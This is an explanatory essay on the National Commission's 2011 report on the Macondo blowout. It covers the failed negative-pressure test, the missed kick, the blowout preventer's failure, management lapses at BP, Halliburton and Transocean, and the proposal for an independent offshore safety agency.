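# Deep Water: the National Commission's 2011 report on the Macondo disaster

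## The Macondo blowout and the commission that investigated it

President Barack Obama appointed the seven-member National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling in 2010 to find out why an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico had blown out and what the United States should change as a result. A blowout is an uncontrolled discharge of oil and gas from a well. This one began on the night of 20 April 2010 at Macondo, a well that the oil company BP was drilling in mile-deep water 49 miles off Louisiana. Gas rose to the Deepwater Horizon, the floating rig above the well, and exploded, killing eleven crew members. The rig burned for about 36 hours and sank, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf in the largest offshore spill in US history.

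Obama announced the commission on 22 May, while the well was still out of control. Its co-chairs were Bob Graham, a former governor of Florida and US senator, and William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency. The other members were Frances Beinecke, president of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group; Donald Boesch, who ran the University of Maryland's centre for environmental science; Terry Garcia of the National Geographic Society; Cherry Murray, dean of engineering at Harvard; and Fran Ulmer, chancellor of the University of Alaska Anchorage and a former lieutenant governor of Alaska. Obama asked them to determine the causes of the disaster, improve the country's ability to respond to spills and recommend reforms to make offshore drilling safer. *Deep Water*, the final report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill,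 came out on 11 January 2011 after about six months' work.

The commission had no subpoena power, so it could not force anyone to testify or hand over documents. Its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, had to persuade companies to cooperate, and ten of them, including all those most closely involved, provided documents and interviews. Bartlit's team published its own longer account, the Chief Counsel's Report, which the commission summarised in the fourth chapter of *Deep Water*, "The Macondo Well and the Blowout". Physical evidence was scarcer. The rig had sunk with the fuller of two sets of instrument data, and engineers were still examining the blowout preventer, the stack of valves that should have sealed the well, when the report went to press. The commissioners admitted that they had put quick answers ahead of a longer and more complete investigation.

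### Mud, cement and the blowout preventer

Oil and gas deep in rock are under high pressure, and drillers have to keep enough pressure in the well to hold them back. If the pressure in the well is too low, oil and gas flow in, and if it is too high, the rock cracks and drilling fluid drains into it. At Macondo, the safe range was very narrow. On 9 April, the rock cracked at 18,193 feet below sea level, and the crew had to stop drilling until they plugged the leak. BP's engineers estimated that they needed fluid weighing about 14.0 pounds per gallon to hold back the reservoir, but that circulating it while drilling deeper would put as much pressure on the rock as fluid weighing nearly 14.5 and might crack it again. They ended the well at 18,360 feet instead of the planned 20,200.

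A barrier is anything that holds oil and gas in a well. The commission counted three at Macondo, including the drilling fluid and the cement. Drilling fluid, which drillers call mud, is a dense blend that the crew pumps down the drill pipe and that comes back up around the outside. It holds back the reservoir only by its weight. The cement goes in after the crew has lined the hole with steel tubes, called casing. Cementers pump it down the inside of the last tube, and it flows out at the bottom and up into the gap between steel and rock, where it hardens. They do this from miles away and judge the result by pressures and volumes at the surface.

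The blowout preventer was there in case both of these failed. The Deepwater Horizon's weighed 400 tons and sat on the wellhead at the seafloor. Two rubber rings at the top, called annular preventers, could squeeze shut around the drill pipe. Below them were five sets of steel rams. Three closed around the pipe and one cut casing. The other, the blind shear ram, had blades that could cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. The crew could trigger it from the rig. If an accident cut the rig's power, communication and hydraulic links to the preventer, a system known as the deadman was supposed to trigger it automatically.

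BP had paid the government a little over $34 million for the lease in 2008, which made it the operator, the company that holds the right to drill and directs the work. Its engineers in Houston designed the well and specified how to drill it, and two BP supervisors on the rig, the Well Site Leaders, directed the contractors. Transocean owned the rig and employed its crew, including the driller, who watches the well from minute to minute, and the toolpusher, who supervises the driller. Halliburton designed and pumped the cement. A Halliburton subsidiary, Sperry Sun, supplied the mudlogger, who monitors the same well data as the driller. Under this arrangement, most of the people who had to judge whether the cement was holding did not know how the cement job had gone.

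### The negative-pressure test

The crew had finished drilling by 20 April. The Deepwater Horizon was to seal the well and leave, and a smaller, cheaper rig would come later to prepare the well for production. Halliburton finished pumping the cement at 12:40 a.m. that day. In the morning BP sent home a team of technicians who had been waiting on the rig to examine the cement with instruments. At noon the crew pumped the well up to 2,500 pounds per square inch (psi). The pressure held for 30 minutes, which showed that the casing did not leak outwards. Only one remaining test would check the cement at the bottom of the well.

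This was the negative-pressure test, in which the crew takes pressure off the well and watches whether anything leaks in. It imitates the conditions the well will have to withstand once the rig has gone. BP intended to replace all the mud in the riser (the mile of pipe between the preventer and the rig), and another 3,300 feet of mud below the seafloor, with seawater. Seawater weighs about 8.6 pounds per gallon, and the mud weighed about 14.0. A column of fluid exerts about 0.052 psi per foot of height for each pound per gallon of weight. Replacing 8,367 feet of mud with seawater would therefore lower the pressure at the bottom of the well by 0.052 × 8,367 × 5.4, or about 2,350 psi, the figure the commission gives. The pressure in the reservoir would then exceed the pressure of the fluid above it, and the cement would have to hold back the difference.

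To set up the test, the crew lowered the drill pipe to 8,367 feet and pumped seawater through it, which drove the mud up past the preventer. They put a fluid called a spacer between the mud and the seawater to keep them from mixing. They closed an annular preventer around the pipe so that the heavy mud still in the riser no longer pressed on the well. They could then open the drill pipe at the rig, let its pressure fall to zero, shut it again and watch. If the cement was sound, nothing would flow out and the pressure would stay at zero.

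The crew began the test at 5:00 p.m. On the first attempt they could not get the pressure below 266 psi, and when they shut the pipe the pressure jumped to 1,262. They also noticed the fluid level in the riser dropping, a sign that spacer was leaking down past the annular preventer. Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's senior man on the rig, ordered them to close the preventer more tightly. The leak might have explained the first reading, but on the second attempt the pressure fell to zero and climbed back to at least 773 psi, and on the third it fell to zero and climbed to 1,400.

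The two Well Site Leaders, Bob Kaluza and Don Vidrine, said that the toolpusher Jason Anderson attributed the 1,400 psi to a "bladder effect". Lee Lambert, a BP trainee who was present, recalled Anderson explaining that the heavy mud in the riser was pressing on the rubber of the annular preventer, which was passing the pressure on to the drill pipe. Lambert did not recall anyone agreeing or disagreeing. Anderson died that night, so this account of his reasoning comes entirely from BP's employees. The commission rejected the explanation because, on the information it had, only a leak into the well could have produced the reading.

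Vidrine then wanted the test repeated on the kill line, one of the narrow pipes that run from the rig to the preventer, because BP had named that line in a permit application to the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that then regulated offshore drilling. The crew bled the kill line to zero. A little fluid came out, then none for 30 minutes, while the drill pipe stayed at 1,400 psi. Both pipes opened into the same space, so they should have shown the same pressure, and a push from above on the rubber should have raised the pressure in both.

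The spacer may have clogged the kill line, in which case the line's reading could not show whether the well was sealed. On BP's instructions, the mud contractor had mixed the spacer from two leftover batches of thick fluid made for plugging cracks in rock. Using the fluid in the well allowed BP to dump it at sea afterwards instead of paying to dispose of it onshore as hazardous waste. Neither BP nor anyone on the rig had used such a mixture as a spacer before. At 8:00 p.m. the Well Site Leaders, in consultation with the crew, nevertheless accepted the kill line's reading and declared the test a success.

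How could experienced men accept two contradictory readings of the same pressure? The commission thought that they had started from the belief that the well could not be flowing and had gone on testing until a result agreed with it. It listed five factors that may have contributed:

- Neither MMS nor the industry had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test, and no rule required one.
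- BP and Transocean had no internal procedures for it and had not formally trained their staff in it.
- BP's Macondo team gave the people on the rig no specific instructions for testing this well.
- BP had no policy, or did not enforce one, that obliged them to call shore for a second opinion on confusing data.
- Poor communication left them without the full context. BP and Halliburton staff knew how difficult the cement job had been, after late changes of plan and troubling laboratory results, but for the most part they did not tell the rig crew.

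Deep Water offered these as possible influences without trying to rank them. The fourth is perhaps the most clearly linked to the outcome. The commission considered the readings clear enough, and an engineer in Houston would have looked at them without first having spent three hours explaining them away.

### The missed kick

At 8:02 p.m. the crew reopened the annular preventer and began to push the remaining mud out of the riser with seawater. BP's procedure called for setting a second cement plug, higher in the well, only after this step. With the preventer open and the mud on its way out, the cement at the bottom was the only physical barrier. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, estimated by computer simulation in *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) that the reservoir pressure overcame the weight of fluid in the well at about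 8:51 p.m. BP's simulation gave 8:52.

A kick is an unplanned flow into a well, and it becomes a blowout if nobody stops it. Gas expands as it rises and pushes the mud above it faster and faster, so a crew needs to catch a kick early. At Macondo, gas expanded more than a hundredfold between the wellhead and the rig. The most reliable signs of a kick are rising volume in the mud tanks and more fluid coming out of the well than the pumps send down. On the evening of the blowout, the crew kept switching mud from tank to tank, and it is unclear whether anyone could still follow the volumes. Drill pipe pressure is a more ambiguous sign, but the rig sent those readings ashore in real time, so they survived the sinking.

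The commission reconstructed the last hour before the blowout largely from recorded well data. Until 9:00 p.m. the pressure in the drill pipe fell steadily, as it should when light seawater replaces heavy mud. At about 9:01 it began to rise, from 1,250 to 1,350 psi over seven minutes, although the pumps were running at a constant rate. At 9:08 the crew stopped the pumps to check that the returning spacer fluid carried no oil and could go overboard. The pressure should then have held or dropped, but it rose by about 250 psi in six minutes, and nobody seems to have noticed.

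During that pause the mudlogger, Joseph Keith, looked at the flow line and, by his own account, saw no flow. His account is hard to reconcile with the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's simulation, in which oil and gas were by then entering the well at about nine barrels a minute, enough to produce strong signs at the surface. The crew restarted the pumps at 9:14 and sent the returning fluid overboard, bypassing the meter that measured the outflow. Four minutes later a relief valve on one of the pumps blew, and the driller, Dewey Revette, sent several men to repair it. When a senior toolpusher called at about 9:20 to ask how things were going, Anderson told him, "It's going fine."

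Shortly before 9:30 Revette noticed that the drill pipe and the kill line again showed different pressures, and the crew stopped the pumps to investigate. The drill-pipe pressure rose by 550 psi in five and a half minutes. At 9:36 Revette had a crewman bleed it off, but it climbed straight back. The same pattern had appeared in the test a few hours earlier, yet neither Revette nor Anderson checked the well for flow or closed it in. At 9:39 the pressure began to fall, probably because oil and gas were pushing the heavy mud up past the end of the drill pipe.

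Mud burst onto the rig floor sometime between 9:40 and 9:43. The crew closed an annular preventer and sent the flow to the mud-gas separator, a device that can handle only small amounts of gassy mud. They could have sent it overboard instead, which would have lowered the risk of the gas igniting. The separator was soon overwhelmed, and the first explosion came at about 9:49.

The commission concluded that the crew could have prevented the blowout, or at least greatly reduced its effects, by reacting in time. It did not claim to know why they had missed the signs, because Revette and Anderson were dead, each operator could arrange the displays as he liked, and the data set that the drilling crew normally relied on was at the bottom of the Gulf. The commission also criticized the equipment, which required men to watch screens for 12 hours at a stretch with no automatic alarm to warn them of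 abnormal pressure.

### Why the preventer did not seal the well

After the explosion, a crewman on the bridge pressed the emergency disconnect button, which should have fired the blind shear ram and released the rig from the well. The panel lit up, but the rig stayed attached. The deadman should then have fired the ram automatically, but the well kept flowing. By the time of the report, tests on the preventer's two control units, the blue and yellow pods, had found a weak battery in one and faulty valves in the other. The commission mentioned poor maintenance as a possible reason, but said it would be wrong to speculate before the forensic examination was finished. Why the ram failed to stop the well was the largest question the commission left open. It also could not say how much each mistake had contributed to the blowout.

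Salvage crews had raised the preventer in September 2010, and the government hired Det Norske Veritas, an engineering firm, to take it apart. The firm's report, *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer* (2011), appeared ten weeks after the commission's. The firm found that the drill pipe had bent to one side of the bore. When the blind shear ram closed, its blades missed part of the pipe, which jammed between the two blocks and held them apart. The firm thought the blowout had pushed a thick joint in the pipe up against the closed annular preventer. The pipe's upper end was stuck there and a pipe ram gripped it lower down, so it bowed in between. In an addendum to the report, Kenney, Levett and Thompson (2011) downgraded this explanation from a plain statement to the most likely scenario. They also rejected some rival explanations. One was that uneven pipe walls had let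 internal pressure distort the pipe, but the walls were uniform.

Det Norske Veritas judged that the ram had most likely closed only on the morning of 22 April, when an underwater robot cut a rod on the preventer and triggered another of its automatic systems. It could not rule out that the deadman had closed the ram earlier.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks the deadman did. Its investigators had unpublished results from a second, court-ordered round of tests, and they ran their own experiments. In their account, bad wiring had drained the blue pod's main battery, leaving that pod useless. The yellow pod had a wiring fault too. The valve that closed the blind shear ram had two electric coils, either of which could open it alone, but someone had wired them so that they opposed each other. With both switched on, the valve should have stayed shut. A second fault cancelled the first. A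 small battery that powered the command to one coil was probably dead, so the other coil worked unopposed. This battery is the weak point in the board's account. It failed during tests on land months later, and the board inferred from the effect of cold on batteries that it had already stopped working on the seabed.

The board also explained the bent pipe differently. At about 9:47 p.m. the pressure in the drill pipe jumped to more than 5,000 psi, which the board took to mean that a pipe ram had closed and sealed the well, though the commission had suspected that the flow was already too strong for that. Above the ram, the pressure inside the pipe was now far higher than the pressure outside it. No pipe is perfectly straight, and the wall on the outside of a curve is slightly longer than the wall on the inside, so the internal pressure pushes harder on it. If the pressure difference is large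 enough, the pipe buckles. Engineers call this effective compression and already allowed for it in pipelines and risers. The board calculated that the force of the flowing oil and gas could not have bent the pipe without it. In the board's account, the explosion set off the deadman minutes later, and the blind shear ram punctured the bent pipe and reopened a well that the crew had closed.

The board could not rule out that the weight of the pipe and equipment above had caused the bending, partly because BP and the preventer's manufacturer, Cameron, did not provide the data it needed to test the idea.

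The disagreement affects one criticism the commission made of the crew, that they should have fired the blind shear ram as soon as mud reached the rig floor. If Det Norske Veritas is right, the pipe was probably bent from the moment the well began to flow, and the ram would have failed whenever they used it. A blind shear ram fired a few minutes earlier might have cut the pipe cleanly if, as the board holds, the pipe bent only when the pipe ram closed. The board's version is more worrying for other rigs because it means drill pipe can buckle inside a preventer even after a crew has successfully closed in the well.

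## Management failures and the claim that they were industry-wide

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill distinguished the blowout's immediate causes, the errors that led directly to it, from its root causes, the conditions that produced those errors. The commission was unsure how to weigh the individual errors but expressed no doubt that the root cause was "a failure of management". It concluded that BP, Halliburton and Transocean had no reliable way to identify a risk, assess it and tell the people who needed to know, and that better management would almost certainly have prevented the blowout. Its case rests largely on four episodes, three at Macondo and one in the North Sea.

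### Six centralizers

Centralizers hold the casing in the middle of the hole while cement rises around it. If the casing lies to one side, the cement flows mainly up the wider gap and leaves channels of mud in the narrower one. Oil and gas can later flow through those channels. BP's original design called for 16 or more centralizers. On 1 April 2010 Brian Morel, a BP engineer, learned that the supplier had only six of the type BP preferred, which screw into the casing. The other type slides onto the casing, and separate collars usually hold it in place. John Guide, who led BP's well team from shore, distrusted those collars because they could slip or snag on the way down.

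BP had also chosen a casing that was hard to cement. Its engineers wanted a "long string", a single run of steel from the seafloor to the bottom of the well. When early computer simulations suggested that they could not cement it reliably, they switched to a shorter design, but a BP expert then corrected some of the inputs and the revised simulations supported the long string. On 15 April Jesse Gagliano, a Halliburton engineer, ran further simulations and found that six centralizers were too few to prevent channels. Guide was out of the office, so a colleague, Gregory Walz, got permission to fly 15 more to the rig. Walz told Guide that BP should respect the modelling, since it had relied on modelling to justify the long string.

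Guide objected the next day. The new centralizers had separate collars and would take ten hours to install, and he feared that pieces would come off in the well. BP used six. Brett Cocales, another BP engineer, disagreed with Morel's view that the extra centralizers were unnecessary, but wrote to him, "who cares, it's done, end of story". He would rather repair a bad cement job than have the casing stick.

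BP did not tell Halliburton what it had decided or ask for a simulation with six centralizers. Halliburton found out because one of its engineers overheard a conversation on the rig. BP's investigators later concluded that the other 15 centralizers had been the right type after all, though Guide disagreed.

The commission could not establish that the missing centralizers had caused the blowout, but it criticized BP for focusing its decision on one danger, a snag, without fully comparing it with the others. Guide had reason to worry about a snag, since another well had suffered one days earlier, and he said of Halliburton's software that "it's wrong a lot". But BP did not require anyone to test his judgement against Gagliano's before the casing went down.

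### Halliburton's cement tests

BP and Halliburton chose a cement lightened with nitrogen bubbles to avoid damaging the fragile rock. The bubbles have to stay small and separate until the cement sets. If they merge, the hardened cement is porous and may let oil and gas through.

Halliburton ran two stability tests in February, and the cement failed both. The company apparently never reported the worse result to BP. Gagliano sent the other on 8 March, attached to an email about an earlier stretch of casing, and did not mention the problem. The commission found no evidence that anyone at BP had looked at it. In mid-April the laboratory tested again with better information about well conditions, and the cement failed again. The commission did not believe that Halliburton had told BP about this failure either.

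The laboratory staff then doubled the time they conditioned the cement before testing, to three hours, and seem to have started another test at about 2:00 a.m. on 18 April. The test normally takes 48 hours, but Halliburton finished pumping the cement into the well less than 47 hours after that time. The new result was arguably a pass, but it did not reach BP until 26 April, six days after the blowout.

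Halliburton disputed this account. According to Snow (2011), in *Panel*, the company said that the commission had "selectively omitted" information and pointed out that BP had directed the work and constrained the cement's design. It also said that its laboratory had run the failed April test incorrectly, but gave the commission too little evidence to support this. Chevron tested the recipe independently for the commission, and its results strongly suggested that the cement was unstable.

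It is less certain whether the bubbles mattered. In *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2014), Judge Carl Barbier, who presided over the main civil case, agreed that the cement was unstable but held that this had not caused the blowout. In his view, the lowest section of casing, the shoe track, had broken open while the crew were trying to close its one-way valves. Cement then flowed out through the breach to the wrong place, and oil and gas later came in through it. The crew had needed 3,142 psi to get mud flowing through the valves, more than four times the pressure they were designed for. Afterwards the mud circulated at 340 psi instead of the predicted 570, and the men on the rig concluded that the gauge was broken.

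The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) raises the further possibility that any foamed cement left inside the shoe track would probably have been too weak to survive the negative-pressure test.

The criticism of BP holds on any of these accounts, because its team had several warnings about the cement and investigated none of them properly. The case against Halliburton depends more on why the cement failed. If Barbier is right, Halliburton's failure to act on the tests was bad management but did not cause this accident.

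### Late changes and an unheeded warning

BP kept rewriting its plan for leaving the well. On 12 April it intended to lock the casing to the wellhead with a device called a lockdown sleeve, and then set a second cement plug less than 1,000 feet below the seafloor. The plan included no negative-pressure test. A version emailed on 14 April added this test and had the crew set the plug while heavy mud still filled the riser. BP sent the Minerals Management Service another version on 16 April. The final version, which Morel emailed at 10:43 a.m. on 20 April, had the crew remove 3,300 feet of mud below the seafloor and empty the riser before setting the plug. The rig crew first saw it at a meeting at 11:00, less than eleven hours before the explosion.

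The depth of the plug is an example of what a review might have caught. BP now wanted to install the lockdown sleeve last. Installing it took 100,000 pounds of force, which BP planned to supply by hanging 3,000 feet of drill pipe beneath the sleeve. Merrick Kelley, who was in charge of these sleeves for BP in the Gulf, had recommended heavier pipe and a plug only about 1,300 feet down. That would have left about 2,000 more feet of mud in the well. By the formula used for the negative-pressure test, that mud would have kept about 560 psi (0.052 × 2,000 × 5.4) of additional pressure on the reservoir.

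BP's experts formally reviewed the initial design of a well, and later design changes went through a process called management of change. Changes to procedures in the last days or weeks typically went through neither check, and the commission found no sign of a formal risk assessment for any of these changes.

In the North Sea episode, on 23 December 2009, the crew of another Transocean rig was replacing mud with seawater, having concluded from a negative-pressure test that the well's only barrier was sound. The barrier failed and mud spewed onto the rig floor, but the crew shut the well in time. Transocean lost 11.2 days of work and more than £5 million.

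Transocean warned in a presentation on the earlier incident that "tested barriers can fail" and that the good test result had blinded the crew to the danger. On 14 April 2010, six days before the Macondo blowout, it sent a milder advisory to part of its North Sea fleet. By Transocean's own account, neither document reached the Deepwater Horizon. The company argued that the earlier incident was irrelevant because it involved a different kind of barrier at a later stage of a well's life. The commission called these differences largely cosmetic, and it is hard to disagree, because the Macondo crew were also relying on one barrier and a test they believed the well had passed.

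### Nine decisions that raised the risk

The commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk at Macondo while potentially saving time. It judged that a less risky alternative was available in every case.

| Decision | Did it save time? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more centralizers of the preferred type | Yes | BP onshore |
| Not waiting for foam-test results or redesigning the cement | Yes | Halliburton, and perhaps BP, onshore |
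| Not examining the cement with instruments | Yes | BP onshore |
| Making the spacer from leftover plugging fluids | Yes | BP onshore |
| Emptying the riser of mud before setting the second plug | Unclear | BP onshore |
| Setting that plug 3,000 feet below the seafloor in seawater | Unclear | BP onshore, with the regulator's approval |
| Installing no additional physical barriers | Yes | BP onshore |
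| Not investigating the negative-pressure readings further | Yes | BP, and perhaps Transocean, on the rig |
| Bypassing the mud tanks and doing other jobs while emptying the riser | Yes | Transocean, and perhaps BP, on the rig |

Seven of the nine decisions saved time, and people onshore made seven of the nine. No one seems to have systematically analyzed the risks of any of them. But the commission said in a footnote that it could not say whether anyone had consciously chosen a riskier option because it was cheaper.

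That caution was right, because the commission had picked these decisions as examples, so the count of seven out of nine cannot show how often BP put speed first. BP had also made at least one costly decision for safety when it stopped drilling more than 1,800 feet short of its target. In any case, the commission did not need to establish a guilty motive, because it argued that financial pressure will bias decisions, whether or not anyone intends it, if nobody has to prove that the quicker method is equally safe.

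The commission did not compare Macondo with wells that other crews had finished safely. Late, informal changes might have been common on those wells too. If so, the changes would explain less about why Macondo blew out, but they would be better evidence of an industry-wide problem.

### From three companies to an industry

The commission wrote that the root causes were "systemic" and, without significant reform of industry practice and government policy, "might well recur". The obvious alternative explanation is that BP was unusually bad at managing safety, and much of the evidence for it is in the commission's own report. *Changing Business as Usual*, the eighth chapter of *Deep Water*, called BP's safety lapses "chronic". BP had three potentially life-threatening accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005,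 and a pipeline in Alaska leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil in 2006. After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board found that BP had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as low injury rates, but neglected process safety, the control of hazards that can destroy a whole plant.

William Reilly, the commission's co-chair, at first assumed that BP was a rogue company. In a hearing published as the House Committee on Natural Resources' *Final Report of the President's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon* (2011), he explained why he had abandoned that view. Two of the three companies that had made serious mistakes were contractors that worked wherever there was offshore oil. Transocean was the world's largest operator of offshore rigs, and Halliburton and its affiliates had worked on most of the world's producing deepwater wells. Reilly found it inconceivable that they made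 such mistakes only when they worked for BP.

The weak point in this inference is that contractors follow their clients' orders. Halliburton and Transocean replied that BP had directed their work. Halliburton had also cemented the Montara well off Australia, which blew out in August 2009 after its cement failed. The Australian inquiry declined to criticize Halliburton because the well's operator had been in control. If a contractor's performance depends mainly on its client, its mistakes at a BP well are little evidence of how it would perform at an ExxonMobil well.

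Reilly's inference is stronger for failures that BP had no part in. Halliburton kept quiet about bad test results, and Transocean did not send its North Sea warning to the Gulf. Habits like these could have endangered any client. In a survey that Transocean commissioned weeks before the blowout, 46 percent of the crew members questioned thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, although the reviewers rated the Deepwater Horizon relatively strong in many respects.

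The commission's two further arguments do not depend on how typical these three companies were. All operators in the Gulf worked under the same rules, which did not require a negative-pressure test or set detailed requirements for testing cement. Many of these rules had begun as standards written by the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobby group. One industry representative told the commission that API's safety proposals increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost any operator could reach.

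The industry was also not ready to contain a blowout in deep water. In the week after Reilly took up his post, Tony Hayward, BP's chief executive, told him that effectively no technology existed to contain one at the seabed. Oil flowed from Macondo for 87 days. Reilly also cited response plans for the Gulf of Mexico that described how to protect walruses, which live in the Arctic.

One accident is enough to establish these last two points. A missing rule is missing for everyone, and if any company had owned equipment to cap a well a mile down, BP would surely have borrowed it. But an investigation of a single well cannot show how other operators run theirs. In its foreword, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill was careful to say only that the failures "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry". It needed evidence from beyond this well to make a stronger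 claim.

One of the National Oil Spill Commission's two sets of figures covers the 79 losses of well control that companies reported in the US Gulf between 1996 and 2009. In a loss of well control, oil or gas flows uncontrolled underground or at the surface. The Commission listed the 79 losses under more than 40 company names. BP and Apache have five each, Chevron has four, Shell has one and ExxonMobil has none. The list shows that BP was far from the only company to lose control of a well, but without the number of wells each company drilled, readers can't judge from it which companies were careful.

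From 2004 to 2009, offshore oil workers in U.S. waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked. Reilly told Congress that the rate was five times that of the North Sea. In written testimony, he and his co-chair, Bob Graham, said that compared with Britain, Norway, Canada and Australia, the United States had the highest reported fatality rate but the lowest reporting of injuries. They took this as a sign that many injuries went unreported.

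The commission attributed the gap in deaths to differences in culture and regulation, since many of the same companies worked on both sides of the Atlantic. That is reasonable, but the gap is weak evidence about the risk of blowouts. The fatality rate mostly measures personal safety, and the commission had itself criticized BP for treating personal safety as a guide to process safety.

A later inquiry by the National Academy of Engineering gave the claim some independent support. In December 2011 it found that the industry and its regulators had relied on blowout preventers despite past warnings that they could fail in an emergency, according to Safety+Health's summary, *Report faults industry, regulators for Deepwater Horizon oil spill*.

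### The industry's objections

API rejected the claim that the failures were industry-wide on the day the report came out. Its director Erik Milito accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident" (Van Ryan 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). Milito ignored the national figures and the evidence about shared rules, but it is fair to object to how much the commission inferred from Macondo about management at companies it had not studied in the same depth.

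Randall Luthi, president of the National Ocean Industries Association (NOIA), a trade body, told the Oil & Gas Journal, in *Spill panel*, that companies had drilled more than 43,000 wells in the Gulf, 14,000 of them in deep water, without a similar accident, and that this was not luck. Luthi had run the Minerals Management Service from 2007 to 2009.

The record shows that such disasters are rare, but only roughly how rare. If each deepwater well carried the same independent risk, one disaster in 14,000 wells would give a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of about one in 550,000 to one in 2,500. A clean record is also a poor guide to a company's defences, as BP's safety record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent until April 2010.

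Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil's chief executive, denied this most directly. The reporter Chris Baltimore (2011) quoted him on 6 January, after the commission released its chapter on the blowout, as saying, "I do not agree that this is an industrywide problem." Tillerson added that the commission "did not investigate the entire industry". He was right about that, and the commission had held up his company as a model, praising the safety cultures that the heads of ExxonMobil and Shell described at its hearing in November 2010.

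ExxonMobil introduced a company-wide system for managing risk in 1992, after the wreck of its tanker Exxon Valdez. Shell prepared safety cases, documents showing that a specific operation is adequately safe, even in the United States, where no rule required them. The commission relied heavily on the two companies' own descriptions of these systems, so its praise was less well supported than its criticism of BP. But there is some other evidence that operators differed. The heads of ExxonMobil and Chevron both appeared before Congress in June 2010, and the commission noted that some industry chiefs had testified that they would never have used a long string at Macondo.

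Despite these differences, the commission made a good case that the problem was systemic in the sense that the industry's rules, contractors and lack of preparation allowed a badly managed operator to cause a catastrophe, and would allow another to do the same. Even Tillerson's company had joined a $1 billion venture to build the containment equipment the industry had lacked. The commission did not prove the stronger claim that most operators managed their wells as badly as BP managed Macondo.

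### Legal blame

Barbier's ruling of September 2014 could be read as settling the matter in API's favour. After a non-jury trial in early 2013 in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, he held that the spill resulted from BP's gross negligence and willful misconduct, which exposed the company to higher penalties under the Clean Water Act. He also found Transocean and Halliburton negligent, and put BP's share of the fault at 67 percent, Transocean's at 30 and Halliburton's at 3, as AFP reported in *US judge finds BP 'grossly negligent' in 2010 oil spill* (2014).

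Gross negligence is, roughly, an extreme departure from ordinary care, so the finding suggests that BP did worse than a typical operator. But the percentages divide the blame only among the companies on trial. They assign none to API, to the other companies that drilled under the same weak standards, or to the federal government, which was a plaintiff even though the commission had condemned its oversight.

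A court must also decide questions that investigators can leave open. Barbier found that poor maintenance had stopped the deadman from closing the blind shear ram on the night of the blowout, and that the ram would otherwise have sealed the well. The Chemical Safety Board concluded the same year that the deadman had worked.

The finding of willful misconduct also leaves open the question in the commission's footnote, because a company can knowingly or recklessly ignore a danger for reasons other than saving money. Even if BP had been greedy as well as reckless, the commission would still have had to ask why no rule, contractor or regulator had stopped it.

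## The failure of regulation and the proposal for an independent safety agency

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department's offshore regulator, was responsible for stopping badly managed wells. It issued drilling permits and inspected rigs, but it also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's revenue from them. A 1978 law required it to promote the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil while protecting workers and the environment. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill concluded that demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for quick permits had often pushed the agency to put development first. The commission traced this conflict to the creation of MMS in 1982, which had given it "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

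MMS was also short of money and technical experts. Over the twenty years before the blowout, its budget for leasing, environmental work and regulation shrank or stayed flat, while deepwater oil production in the Gulf grew rapidly.

Under several administrations, MMS tried to require a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS), a documented plan by which an operator manages its risks and those of its contractors. The industry opposed it, and the requirement came only in September 2010, five months after the blowout. MMS also planned to make companies report more data on accidents, but dropped the plan after companies complained about the cost and the White House's budget office agreed with them. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses, which can be early signs of a serious accident.

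Besides MMS, the commission blamed the industry, members of Congress and several administrations for either resisting stronger rules and better funding or failing to support them.

### A plug approved in under 90 minutes

On 16 April 2010, four days before the blowout, BP asked MMS for permission to set its second cement plug 3,300 feet below the seafloor. The normal limit was 1,000 feet. MMS could allow exceptions case by case, but only if the alternative was at least as safe. An official approved the request in less than 90 minutes.

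BP had told MMS that it needed a deep plug to protect the lockdown sleeve on the wellhead and would make the plug longer to compensate. After speaking to BP, the MMS official accepted that the sleeve required about 3,000 feet, although BP's own specialist had recommended a much shallower plug. The National Commission could not tell what, if anything, the official had done to check that the deeper plug was equally safe. It attributed the approval to inadequate training and guidance. Like BP, MMS also tended to overlook late changes in procedure.

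The untrained official's quick approval of the plug is good evidence that MMS lacked expertise, but weak evidence that its conflicting duties did harm at Macondo. Nothing in the commission's account suggests that the official was thinking about lease revenue. An equally untrained official at an independent agency might have approved the plug just as quickly.

### The proposed agency

The commission wanted to divide the work of MMS among three bodies: one for safety and environmental enforcement, one for leasing and environmental science, and one for revenue. The safety agency would stay inside the Interior Department so it could coordinate with the leasing office, but Congress would pass a separate law giving it independent authority.

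The president would appoint the proposed safety agency's director, with Senate confirmation, for five or six years, which is longer than a presidential term. The director would need an engineering or technical background. The agency would pay engineers and inspectors on salary scales like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which would help it compete for skilled staff.

The money would come from fees on the offshore industry instead of general taxation. The Federal Communications Commission was already funded this way. Oil and gas companies were then paying only about $10 million a year in inspection fees, about 3 percent of the regulator's budget.

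The proposed safety agency would approve or deny all drilling and production permits, inspect rigs with and without notice, and investigate accidents and near misses. It would also write the safety rules and decide whether a company was fit to hold a lease. Congress would transfer some duties to it from the Coast Guard and the pipeline regulators.

### Adding the safety case

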